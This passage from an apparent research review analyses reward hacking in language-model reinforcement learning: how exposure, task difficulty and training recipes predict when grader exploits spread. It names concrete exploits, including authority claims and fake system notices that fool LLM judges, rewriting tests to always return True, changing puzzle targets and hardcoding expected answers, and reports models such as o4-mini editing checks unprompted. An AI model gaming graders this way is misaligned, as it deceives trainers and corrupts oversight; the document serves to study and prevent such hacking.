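The judge accepted the proof claim at a much higher rate, 90 percent, but the policy produced it in only 0.59 percent of samples, for an exposure of about 1.35. The policy adopted the authority claim first, at step 60, although an audit of the judge alone would have suggested the proof claim.

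| Judge | Exploit | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Took hold at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | Authority claim | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| | Proof claim | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Proof claim | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

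The conflict is reversed in the last pair, where the policy tried the fake system notice more often but the judge accepted the proof claim at three times the rate. Lyu and colleagues trained each pair twice, and the exploit with the higher exposure came first in all six runs.

Lyu and colleagues trained a policy only if its highest exposure was at least 2.5 and also at least 1.3 times the next highest. They dropped one planned pair because resampling the measurements often changed which exploit had the highest exposure. The six successes therefore show that exposure predicts the winning exploit when one has a clear lead, but not how well it predicts the winner in near ties.

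### Why one lucky sample is not enough

Exposure also predicted roughly when an exploit would take hold. Over the 12 first exploits in the main runs, onset fell almost exactly as one over exposure, so doubling the exposure halved the number of steps. The fitted curve is approximately

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

For the authority claim, which has an exposure of 3.33, this gives a predicted onset at step 82, with a 90 percent window from 44 to 153. The observed onset was at step 60. In all six runs with two exploits, onset fell inside the window but came early, at 62 to 73 percent of the predicted step. Every run used the same training recipe, but Deng and colleagues' coding runs show that onset also depends on the recipe.

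The curve makes sense if an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards before it spreads. Exploits in the main runs collected 234 to 804 rewarded responses before they took hold. The exploit that collects rewards fastest at the start will usually reach a few hundred first. Its rate rises along the way, because each reward makes the exploit somewhat more common. The 12 winners collected rewards at average rates of 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial exposure.

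Without planted exploits, the policy was far below this range. It was expected to produce about eight exploits in a whole run, an exposure of at most 0.028, while even the quickest case above needed 234 rewards. An exploit developed in all three runs with planted exploits and in none of the three matching runs without them. Extending the fitted curve to an exposure of 0.028 would put onset beyond step 11,000, although that is far outside the range of the data.

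If the judge accepts these strings, such a policy will almost certainly discover one. But an exploit that starts at 1 in 9,200 responses has to become 460 times as common to reach even 5 percent, and after each reward, thousands of other rollouts change the policy before the exploit appears again. Lyu and colleagues found that even planted strings faded during training unless the judge accepted them.

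No exploit in the main runs took hold from an exposure below 1.92. This cutoff was set using only the core judges' results, so the held-out judges are a fairer test of it. It correctly predicted whether an exploit would take hold in eight of the nine held-out runs. The cutoff applies to 300-step runs with this recipe, and a longer run might give weaker exploits time to spread.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

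All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, even exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 did not lead to exploitation. The judges accepted the same share of exploit attempts, 14.7 percent, on hard and easy problems.

The difference comes from the honest answers in the group. Under the advantage formula given earlier, a rewarded rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer of the others are rewarded. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of all responses to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of all responses to easy ones. A rewarded exploit therefore had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

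Rejected attempts matter too, because they push the exploit down. Suppose that a judge accepts an exploit with probability a, in groups where a share q of all rollouts earns a reward. Leaving out a small correction for group size, a rewarded attempt has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and a rejected one has −√(q/(1 − q)). The average over attempts is

a√((1 − q)/q) − (1 − a)√(q/(1 − q)) = (a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

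An exploit's average advantage is positive only if the judge accepts the exploit at a higher rate (a) than it accepts the group as a whole (q). When q is 0.22, as on hard problems, the authority claim (a = 0.61) has an average advantage of 0.94. When q is 0.64, as on easy problems, its average advantage is about −0.06, so training slightly discourages it. The proof claim (a = 0.90) still has a positive advantage on easy problems, but only a third as large as on hard ones.

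Exposure leaves out this comparison. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied propensity by average advantage instead of by acceptance rate, the share of correct comparisons in the core runs rose from 97.4 to 99.3 percent, mainly because the new score ranks the harmless exploits on easy problems lower. However, the easy and hard problems also came from different mixes of sources, and they did not train on sets drawn from a single source, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of difficulty. Difficulty is still the more likely explanation, because the gap in acceptance persists among problems from one source.

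Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found a similar condition in a toy model that multiplies single digits. The grader accepted one wrong answer on each of 64 problems, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Wrong answers made up about 13 percent of rewarded responses before training. After training, that share fell to 2.5 percent when each problem had its own wrong answer, and averaged 16 percent when all 64 had the same one, with a range of 2 to 56 percent across ten runs. Whether hacking rose or fell overall depended on the learning rate, but hacking increased with sharing at every learning rate at which training was stable. When the grader rejects a wrong answer on one problem, training also makes that answer less likely on the others, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. The model therefore tends to exploit a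 flaw less when only a few problems have it.

The result also suggests that exposure will be inaccurate when propensity and acceptance rate are correlated across problems, because exposure multiplies their averages. Suppose a policy tries an exploit in 2 percent of rollouts and the grader accepts it on half the problems. The product is 1 percent, but if all the attempts fall on problems where the grader accepts the exploit, it is rewarded in 2 percent of rollouts.

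### Takeovers and patches

A later exploit can replace the first one to take hold. In four two-exploit runs, the exploit that took hold first had the lower acceptance rate. In three of these, the other exploit took hold 10 to 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300, even though its exposure before training had been only 0.89 to 1.46.

The average advantage explains the reversal. As the authority claim fills the groups, q rises toward that claim's acceptance rate of 0.61, and the claim's average advantage falls toward zero. The proof claim, which the judge accepts 90 percent of the time, now has an average advantage of about 0.59 each time it appears. In one of the four runs, the authority claim kept its place because the proof claim had already dropped out of the policy's responses. Including the other experiments, a second exploit took hold in six runs, and each time the judge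 accepted it more often than the first. Acceptance rate is therefore a poor predictor of which exploit comes first, but a better predictor of which one can replace it.

Lyu and colleagues simulated repairing a grader flaw by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one exploit. They chose runs in which, among the remaining exploits, the one with the highest exposure was not the one with the highest acceptance rate. In two runs, the rule blocked the exploit with the highest acceptance rate, and the original winner won again. In another, it blocked the original winner, and the exploit with the next-highest exposure won instead.

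The prediction from exposure failed only in the fourth run. With the original winner blocked, the fake system notice had the highest exposure, but the judge accepted it only 30 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for all the policy's responses. Its frequency stayed flat, and the authority claim, third in exposure, won instead. The exploit with the highest acceptance rate won none of the four runs. Blocking the winner delayed exploitation by 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, so repairing one flaw does little while the policy can still find others.

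### Two judges with the same starting policy

Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained policies against two of these judges, one fine-tuned from the other. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate, but the policy trained against it began to exploit it after about 450 steps. The original model also accepted many nonsense answers in static tests, but the policy trained against it didn't exploit this weakness. They suggested that their policy wasn't strong enough to do so.

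Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems and "Thought process:" on 61 percent, compared with 13 and 37 percent for the original. On hard problems, all three versions of the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge, but only one exploited the original. That version was also the only one whose top exposure against the original judge exceeded 1.92. A policy of the same strength could therefore exploit the original judge if it already favoured the right string.

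Since the starting policy was the same, the difference between the judges must come from how they grade. It may not come entirely from fine-tuning, because only the fine-tuned judge saw the original question in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that judges are considerably harder to fool when the question is left out.

### Beyond one small model

Lyu and colleagues studied one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics with integer answers, for 300 steps. They also planted the propensities to exploit, but other policies have found some of the same exploits without help. In work by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, a policy with 7 billion parameters discovered the "{" exploit with no planted examples. In a run by Zhao and colleagues, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens as the policy learned that a judge with 72 billion parameters would accept an opening phrase alone. *Checking the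 Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes another experiment in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The rate of 1 in 9,200 therefore applies to one small policy, and other models may try an exploit much more often at the start of training.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that starting frequency matters. The study trained models on arithmetic with a grader that accepted any response containing a chosen word or phrase. The outcome depended on how often this trigger appeared at first and whether responses containing it tended to be correct, not on the grader's overall error rate at the start. Triggers that went with wrong answers ruined the model's accuracy if they were common at first and faded away if they were rare. Rare triggers that went with correct answers could still spread,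 because training rewarded the correct answers and the triggers became more frequent along with them.

Exposure would underrate such a trigger, since it counts only the rewards that the exploit earns at the start. This omission mattered little in Lyu and colleagues' experiment because their exploits replace the whole answer and so never accompany a correct one. It matters more for graders of open-ended writing, where a response can do the task and flatter the judge at the same time. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a policy a bonus for habits such as praising its own work. Hacking never began in two of the eight combinations of habit and task, which Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute to the rarity of the habit. In the other six, it began between steps 68 and 478, generally later for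 habits that had seldom coincided with good responses early in training. With only six cases, this pattern is suggestive at best.

An exposure audit also covers only the exploits on its list. Lyu and colleagues could compute 14 exposures because others had already published the 14 patterns, and a stronger policy might find a fifteenth. Watching the rewards during training would not reveal it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a complete record of prompts, responses and rewards looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Finding an unlisted exploit therefore requires checking accepted answers by a means other than the grader.

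## From first reward to takeover, and what the training recipe adds

A single reward barely changes a policy. For an exploit to take over, its share of the rollouts has to grow from perhaps one in a thousand to almost all of them, while training also reinforces every honest solution that passes. How fast it grows depends on how common the exploit is at the start and how much more reward it earns than the policy's other responses, which varies with the difficulty of the tasks. It also depends on the training recipe, which includes the prompts, their order, the number of rollouts per prompt, the learning rate and the other settings of a run.

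### A simple growth law

Let p be the share of rollouts that use the exploit, so its odds are p/(1 − p). Suppose each training step raises these odds by 25 percent. An exploit that starts in 1 percent of rollouts reaches 9 percent after 10 steps, 47 percent after 20 and 89 percent after 30. On a chart of the run, the exploit's share looks almost flat at first and then rises quickly, although its odds grow at the same rate throughout.

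If each step multiplies the odds by eˢ, and s is small and constant, the share follows the logistic equation:

dp/dt = s · p(1 − p)

The factor p appears because training reinforces only what the policy samples, and the factor 1 − p appears because the exploit can grow only at the expense of other responses. The equation is a special case of the covariance rule that Soubki and colleagues derived. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average reweighting of responses with the trait and that of responses without it.

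The logarithm of the odds rises by s at every step, so an exploit with a starting share of p₀ reaches half of all rollouts after

ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / s

steps. That is 4.6/s for an exploit that starts at 1 percent and 6.9/s for one that starts at 0.1 percent. Being ten times rarer adds only half as much time again, whereas halving s doubles the time.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses similar approximations for how reinforcement learning selects among ways of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyzed an idealized form of GRPO and found that a success rate of 100 percent, the top of the curve, is almost always a fixed point, where further training leaves the rate unchanged. Success in that analysis means earning the reward, honestly or by cheating.

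A constant s is an idealization. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) derives the same law for any number of competing responses, but notes that it assumes a special kind of update. Under ordinary gradient ascent on a policy with one adjustable score per response, rare responses grow more slowly. For a single exploit competing with everything else, s is then proportional to p(1 − p), so it is tiny at first. Geodesic proved that when two responses in its toy policy earn the same top reward, the one that starts out more common keeps growing relative to the other. With a constant s, their ratio would never change.

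GRPO partly offsets the handicap of being rare, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If only the exploit earns a reward, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it leaves s proportional to √(p(1 − p)) instead of p(1 − p), and the time to reach half is

c(1 − 2p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀))

where c depends on the learning rate. Under this version, an exploit that is ten times rarer takes about three times as long.

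### Six planted words

An experiment by Prime Intellect allows a rough test of both formulas. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model, to write stories about an ancient forest. A hidden reward favoured stories that contained a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. The company tested six words, each in a separate run of 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The last two columns below show the formulas' predictions for the steps to half. The predictions use s = 0.227, chosen to fit "Forgotten" and "Midnight", and c = 2.8, chosen to fit the four words that took between 1 and 100 steps.

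| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps to half | Constant s | Slower growth when rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 22 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 41 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 50 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 | 28 | 71 |

The logistic law fits above about 1 percent. With s = 0.227, the odds rise by about 25 percent per step, and a word twice as common reaches 50 percent about three steps sooner. Prime Intellect estimates three to five steps. Only two words test the law in this range, so the agreement is weak evidence for it.

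Below 1 percent, the law greatly underestimates the time needed. "Ocean" and "Copper" took nearly twice as long as it predicts. "Tuesday" had reached only 47.7 percent at step 100, although the law predicts it would pass half before step 30. Prime Intellect attributes the delay to an early search phase. Most of the delay must come after the first rewards, while the word is still too rare for each step to reinforce it much. Waiting for the first sample can't explain much of it, because a word that appears in 0.16 percent of stories should turn up about once every five steps.

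The formula with slower early growth does better on the rare words, but it still predicts that "Tuesday" reaches half too soon, possibly because it assumes large groups. For a response that appears once in 640 rollouts, it implies an advantage of about 25, but a lone success in a group of 16 gets only 3.9.

The starting frequencies are also uncertain. All six match multiples of 1/640 after rounding, which suggests that Prime Intellect sampled 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one of them, "Copper" in two and "Ocean" in three. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115, so "Tuesday" may have been much rarer than "Copper" or no rarer.

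The words also differ in how well they suit the task. A forest story can easily mention a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and rewarding "Copper" hardly affected the model's other vocabulary. Rewarding "Tuesday" led to a different kind of story. The share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" rose by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. An exploit that requires a new kind of response may well spread more slowly than an equally rare one that fits into what the policy already writes.

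### Can an exploit be too rare to spread?

Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor" for hacks, and that a low starting frequency slows hacking without ruling it out. This is right in principle, and the frequency of "Tuesday" was still rising when the run ended. But the rarest word in the experiment appeared in about 1 of 640 responses. A run of 100 steps with 128 responses each would contain about 20 uses of such a word even if the policy learned nothing. A word with a probability of 1 in a million would have only a 1.3 percent chance of appearing in the same run.

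The experiment therefore covers only exploits that a run is almost certain to discover. For rarer ones, the best evidence so far comes from the unseeded policy of Lyu and colleagues, in which exploits that appeared once in 9,200 responses did not take hold within 300 steps. A hidden keyword is also an unusually easy exploit, because it always triggers the reward and fits in almost any story. By contrast, a policy that exits early gives up the chance of an honest solution, and a grader may reject the attempt.

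Some exploits are therefore too rare to spread in a run of a given length. A longer run, a higher learning rate or weaker competition from honest responses lowers the frequency an exploit needs in order to spread.

### How task difficulty changes the speed

The growth rate s depends on how much more reward the exploit earns than other attempts. While the exploit is rare, s is roughly proportional to its average advantage, which helped explain why exploits took hold only on hard problems in the runs of Lyu and colleagues. For an exploit that always works, the average advantage is 2 if honest attempts succeed 20 percent of the time and 0.5 if they succeed 80 percent of the time, so the exploit spreads a quarter as fast on the easier tasks. Starting from a 1 percent share of attempts, it might reach half after 23 steps on the hard tasks and 92 on the easy ones.

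The gap also changes as the policy learns. If the success rate of honest attempts rises from 20 to 80 percent before the exploit has spread, the exploit's growth slows. If honest attempts always succeed, the exploit has no advantage left, but if their success rate levels off below 100 percent, the exploit can still take over eventually. In Geodesic's simulation with an honest success rate of 80 percent, a policy that first learned the honest behaviour switched to the hack after enough further training.

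Prime Intellect varied the difficulty of the task directly, using "silver" as the hidden word. The model had to write short texts on topics such as the benefits of exercise while meeting up to nine requirements, for example using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. The reward was a weighted average of a visible score for meeting these requirements and a bonus for using "silver".

| What the visible score required | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
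|---|---|---|
| Passing every check | Near 0 throughout | 38 |
| Passing the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking came sooner both when the task was impossible and when it was trivial. Lyu and colleagues' policies did not exploit the judge on easy problems, but their experiment rewarded exploits differently. There, the exploit replaced the answer, and a correct answer already earned the full reward, so exploiting the judge could not increase it. "Silver" earns a bonus on top of the visible score. Once every response gets a perfect visible score, the bonus is the only difference training can act on. Easy tasks therefore protect against exploits that replace the work, but not against those that a policy can add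 to it.

Prime Intellect gives only one figure for each setting, so small differences, such as 51 against 58 steps, may be due to chance. The full range, from 38 to 77 steps, is less likely to be.

Some attempts to discourage the word backfired. In one run, a new requirement banned every word containing the letter "v", including "silver". The visible score became harder to raise, and the model hacked more. In another, a system message told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. "Silver" took off at step 41, compared with step 64 without the message. A 3-billion-parameter version of the model showed the same pattern, with takeoff at step 53 with the message and step 66 without it. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made related words more likely, even in an instruction to avoid them. When a message permitted the model to optimize for any scoring pattern, "silver"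 took off earlier in the smaller model but did not take off within 100 steps in the larger one.

### Different recipes for the same flaw

Keywords are a convenient substitute for real exploits. Deng and colleagues studied actual cheating on programming tasks, and on a much larger scale, with 325 runs under 33 recipes and more than 19 million rollouts. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems. In most runs, the grader had the overwritable `run_tests()` flaw described earlier. In the others, it also accepted any program that passed the examples shown in the prompt, so a policy could hardcode the answers to those examples.

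Deng and colleagues define onset as the point at which hacking occurs in half of all rollouts. Some policies that hacked more before training took considerably longer to reach onset than others that had hardly hacked at all. This is consistent with the growth law, under which a policy that starts at 1 percent with an s of 0.1 needs 46 steps to reach half, while one that starts at 0.1 percent with an s of 0.2 needs only 35.

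This finding is compatible with exposure being a successful predictor. Lyu and colleagues ranked exploits within a single run, where every exploit competes with the same honest behavior under the same learning rate and group size. The order therefore depends mainly on how often the policy tries each exploit and how often the grader accepts it. Their timing formula, in which onset time is inversely proportional to exposure, also came from runs that shared a recipe. Deng and colleagues compared runs that differed in the conditions Lyu and colleagues held constant.

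Chance also makes a large difference between runs. For each of eight recipes, Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times with different random seeds. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median onset of the other five, the prediction was off by 23.5 percent on average.

Their simulator, SimHack, did better, with no training on the target recipe. For every prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. At each step, it draws responses from these probabilities, weights each by its reward relative to the others for the same prompt, and updates the probabilities for all prompts. Fitting the simulator to real runs sets the strength of these effects, including how much a hack on one prompt encourages hacking on another. Fitted to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe, SimHack predicted the larger model's median onset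 with an average error of 11.3 percent. It still needs samples from the starting policy, so it can only supplement a measurement of the prior.

One of the eight recipes, which used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 7 × 10⁻⁵, made the average error look smaller because both methods predicted its onset with zero error. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9 percent for SimHack and 26.9 percent for the five real runs. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset when a run never reaches half, so most runs at the lower rate probably never did. The learning rate alone may thus have determined whether hacking became dominant before training ended.

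### Rollouts, prompt order and prompts that spread hacking

Hacking also started earlier when Deng and colleagues sampled more rollouts per prompt, comparing 16, 32 and 64. They suggest that larger groups give the policy more chances to discover a rare hack, but discovery was probably not the main obstacle. If the larger model attempted the hack in 0.09 percent of responses, the rate that *Steering RL Training* found for a model of the same size, then training with 256 rollouts per step would produce an attempt about once every four steps. The size of the advantage may matter more. A hack that is the only success in its group has an advantage of 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64.

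Part of the effect also comes from measuring the start of hacking in steps. Each step with 64 rollouts per prompt contains four times as many responses as a step with 16, so hacking could start at an earlier step and still require more responses in total.

The order of the prompts also affected how soon hacking began. The common practice of starting with easy problems and moving on to harder ones led to hacking sooner than many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because it groups the hard problems late in the run, where correct solutions are scarce and compete only weakly with a hack the policy has already found.

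They then used SimHack to search for safer orders. They picked the four hand-designed curricula that looked best in simulation and trained real models on them. With the same prompts, grader and starting model, onset, the point at which hacking became dominant, came 96.6 percent later on average than under four ordinary curricula: random order, easy problems first, and the most hackable problems first or last. The selected curricula also had a 4.7 percent relative gain in the rate of correct solutions without hacking before onset. The comparison slightly favors the selected curricula because the ordinary ones include the risky easy-first order.

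Some prompts seem to spread hacking more than others. SimHack's fitted coefficients estimate how much a rewarded hack on one prompt raises hacking on the rest. The top-ranked prompt is a problem about counting the ways to colour a grid, and the sample response hardcodes answers for three grid sizes and returns 0 for all others. How often hacks occur would not have been enough to identify such prompts. Among the programs that the grader accepted for passing only the visible examples, most were at first ordinary wrong attempts and blatant hardcoding was rare, but hardcoding eventually dominated. One likely reason is that copying out expected answers works on every problem that shows them, while a wrong algorithm passes one problem's examples by luck. But the coefficients are estimates from a fitted model, and training without the top-ranked prompts would more directly test whether they spread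 hacking.

### Planted biases that fit the task

The self-praise experiment mentioned earlier used CHERRL, an environment that Wang and colleagues built to study hacking of language-model judges. They trained Qwen3-4B with two judges. One scored responses against a list of criteria, and the other added a fixed bonus for a planted habit, which was particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a rigid format. They trained a policy on each habit with two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions. They dated the onset of hacking to the step where the judges' scores had clearly diverged and the habit had become common among high-scoring responses.

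The bonus was the same size each time, so it can't explain why onset varied so widely. Wang and colleagues computed an odds ratio for each habit over the first 60 steps, before any hacking, by dividing the odds that a good response showed the habit by the odds that a poor one did. A ratio below 1 means the habit was more common in poor responses than in good ones.

| Tasks | Habit | Odds ratio | Onset step |
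|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each set of tasks, a higher ratio went with an earlier onset. A habit that occurs mostly in poor responses starts at a disadvantage that the bonus must overcome. But the habits differed in other ways that could affect onset, such as how common they were at the start. The mechanism is plausible, since Soubki and colleagues reproduced it in a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. In that policy, a trait that never earned reward itself became more common when it tended to accompany good responses and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones.

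After onset, most of the habits spread quickly, but the rigid format spread slowly. Its share of high-scoring responses took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. When Wang and colleagues told the model to use each habit, it produced the format 66 percent of the time and the others at least 95 percent. Some exploits therefore spread slowly because the policy can't carry them out reliably.

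The tasks also determined whether some habits spread. Blessings took over by step 68 on health questions but never on instructions, while the format took over on instructions but never on health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that habits failed to spread where they were too rare. If so, a habit's frequency must depend on the prompts as well as the model, because the starting model was the same in both cases.

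### Task difficulty and recipe as a third factor

Reward hacking requires both a flaw in the grader and a pretrained prior under which the policy sometimes samples an exploit of that flaw. Whether the exploit becomes common within a given run also depends on task difficulty and the training recipe. These affect how rare an exploit can be at the start and still take over before training ends, but no learning rate or order of prompts can make a policy learn an exploit that it never samples or that the grader never accepts.

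The training recipe and the pretrained prior can partly compensate for each other. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more task diversity can offset a lower starting probability, and the amount needed follows a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

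The boundary between recipe and prior isn't always clear, because the propensity to hack depends on the prompts. Switching from instructions to health questions changes both the recipe and that propensity. Changes to the learning rate, the number of rollouts per prompt or the order of a fixed set of prompts are easier to attribute to the recipe, because they leave the starting policy and the grader unchanged. Deng and colleagues found that each of these could substantially change when hacking began.

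A safer recipe may only delay reward hacking. If the exploit always passes and honest attempts sometimes fail, the exploit keeps an advantage, and the policy will tend to find it if training runs long enough. Even a delay is useful to developers who stop training before hacking starts. With a pass-or-fail reward, it also gives the policy longer to learn the task, and if honest attempts become reliable before the exploit spreads, the exploit would add little reward.

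## How earlier training makes some exploits likelier than others

Lyu and colleagues chose which exploits to plant in their policy and in what amounts. The second premise of the argument is the broader claim that whatever a model learned before reinforcement learning largely determines what it tries. Testing this requires changing the earlier training while keeping the grader and the reinforcement learning recipe fixed. Researchers have done this convincingly for supervised fine-tuning, less convincingly for training on documents that only describe cheating, and hardly at all for pretraining.

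### One flawed grader and eight models

The Countdown-Code task of Khalifa and colleagues gives the model two short files. The first, `solution.py`, contains a puzzle and a blank for the answer:

```
numbers = [6, 83, 96, 10]
target = 57
expr = None  # edit this!
```

The second, `test.py`, contains a function, `verify_solution`, that checks that the expression uses each number exactly once and equals the target. One correct answer here is 83 − 10 − 96/6. The prompt asks the model to return edited versions of both files and states that the model will earn a reward only if the test passes. The prompt does not forbid changing the test, so the model can cheat by making `verify_solution` always return True or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

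Khalifa and colleagues rewarded a passing test and correct formatting, and used the hidden check against the original puzzle only to measure hacking. They trained eight openly available models from the Qwen and Llama families with GRPO for five passes through 4,000 puzzles. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although the flaw remained exploitable.

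All eight models faced the same grader, so its flaw alone can't explain why only two hacked. The comparison doesn't show which part of their earlier training made the difference, because the models differ in size, pretraining data and later tuning. Chance may also have played a part, given how much the onset of hacking varied between identical runs in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

### About 190 hacks among 15,599 examples

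Khalifa and colleagues then changed the prior directly. They collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these, or roughly 190, were hacks. When o4-mini could not find a valid expression, it sometimes rewrote the check or made it return True, though nobody had asked it to cheat.

The models that had not hacked were fine-tuned to imitate this dataset for five passes, then trained with reinforcement learning. Their hacking rate was still near zero when reinforcement learning began. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked without the fine-tuning, began hacking within 100 steps. By the end, it hacked on 96.3 percent of puzzles when always choosing the most likely token and on 85 percent with ordinary sampling. Qwen3-8B reached a similar rate more slowly. In both models, the share of correct solutions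 fell as hacking increased.

A further run shows that the hacks in the fine-tuning data were responsible for the later hacking. Khalifa and colleagues removed these examples, about one in eighty, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model ended up solving about 78 percent of the puzzles honestly. This is the clearest evidence for the second premise, because both runs used the same starting model, flawed grader and recipe, and the only important difference was whether the data included the hacks.

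The speed is roughly what the exposure calculation suggests. With 32 puzzles per step and 8 rollouts for each, a policy that hacked as often as its fine-tuning data would produce about 3.1 hacks per step, all of them successful because overriding the test always works. At that exposure, Lyu and colleagues' fitted curve puts onset near step 90. Their recipe, task and definition of onset were different, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, it shows how a hacking rate that looks like zero on a chart can be enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

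The same examples affected the models differently. Llama 3.1 8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even after the model imitated the hacks, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B hacked less than 20 percent of the time. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining or later tuning protected the 8B Llama model, but they did not test this.

EleutherAI found a similar difference without any reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested the models on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35 percent of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. Fine-tuning on hacks therefore adds to a prior that already differs between models, and that prior partly determines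 how far the hacking generalizes.

### Share or number of hacks

The resistant models might simply have seen too few hacks. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues built fine-tuning sets of exactly 2,000 examples and varied the share of hacks by swapping them for honest solutions. Keeping the size fixed separates the effect of the share from the effect of more fine-tuning. They used three models with 3 billion parameters and measured hacking during the reinforcement learning that followed:

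| Hacks in the fine-tuning set | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (100 examples) | About 80% | About 19% | About 40% |
| 10% or 20% (200 or 400 examples) | About 80% | About 45–52% | About 45–52% |

In all three models, hacking rose most slowly in the 5 percent version. The three versions of the Llama model still ended at about the same level of hacking. For the two Qwen models, a smaller share of hacks also meant less hacking at the end.

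Llama 3.2 3B was used in both experiments. In the earlier one, it trained on about 190 hacks among 15,599 examples and hacked less than 20 percent of the time. In this one, it trained on only 100 hacks among 2,000 examples and hacked about 80 percent of the time. This suggests that the share of hacks matters more than their number, although the larger set also contained far more honest solutions. Khalifa and colleagues contrast their result with research on data poisoning in which a nearly fixed number of bad examples was enough at any dataset size. Their set with 20 percent hacks needed 400 of them, about twice as many as the filtered data contained, so it must have included repeats or additional traces.

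Honest examples in the fine-tuning data may affect later hacking as much as the hacks do. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up hacking about 60 percent of the time. After fine-tuning on a set of 5 percent hacks and 95 percent honest solutions, it levelled off at about 19 percent. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is loose. One plausible explanation is that fine-tuning made the model better at the puzzles, so exploits had less advantage over honest solutions.

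### Which of the two exploits a model used

The prior also seems to affect how a model hacks. Khalifa and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had first imitated o4-mini. When the smaller model hacked, it always changed the target in `solution.py`, never the test. The larger model rewrote the test in more than 99.9 percent of its hacks.

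On the puzzle shown above, the smaller model tried three expressions, got 29, 163 and 175, and suggested that the problem might contain an error. It then set the target to 175 and submitted the expression that produced it. The larger model wrote that no combination seemed to work, replaced the test with one that always returns True and left the answer blank.

The larger model imitated hacks in which o4-mini had rewritten the test. The smaller model's exploit is closer to a failed honest attempt, since it does the arithmetic and then changes the question to fit its answer. A model that often reaches the wrong number needs only a small further step to write that number down as the target.

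However, the two models differ in both size and training, and a larger model might have rewritten the test anyway. A cleaner comparison would fine-tune the 3B model on o4-mini's hacks and see whether it switched exploits. Lyu and colleagues' experiment with planted exploits is better evidence, because its three policies started as the same model and differed only in the doses.

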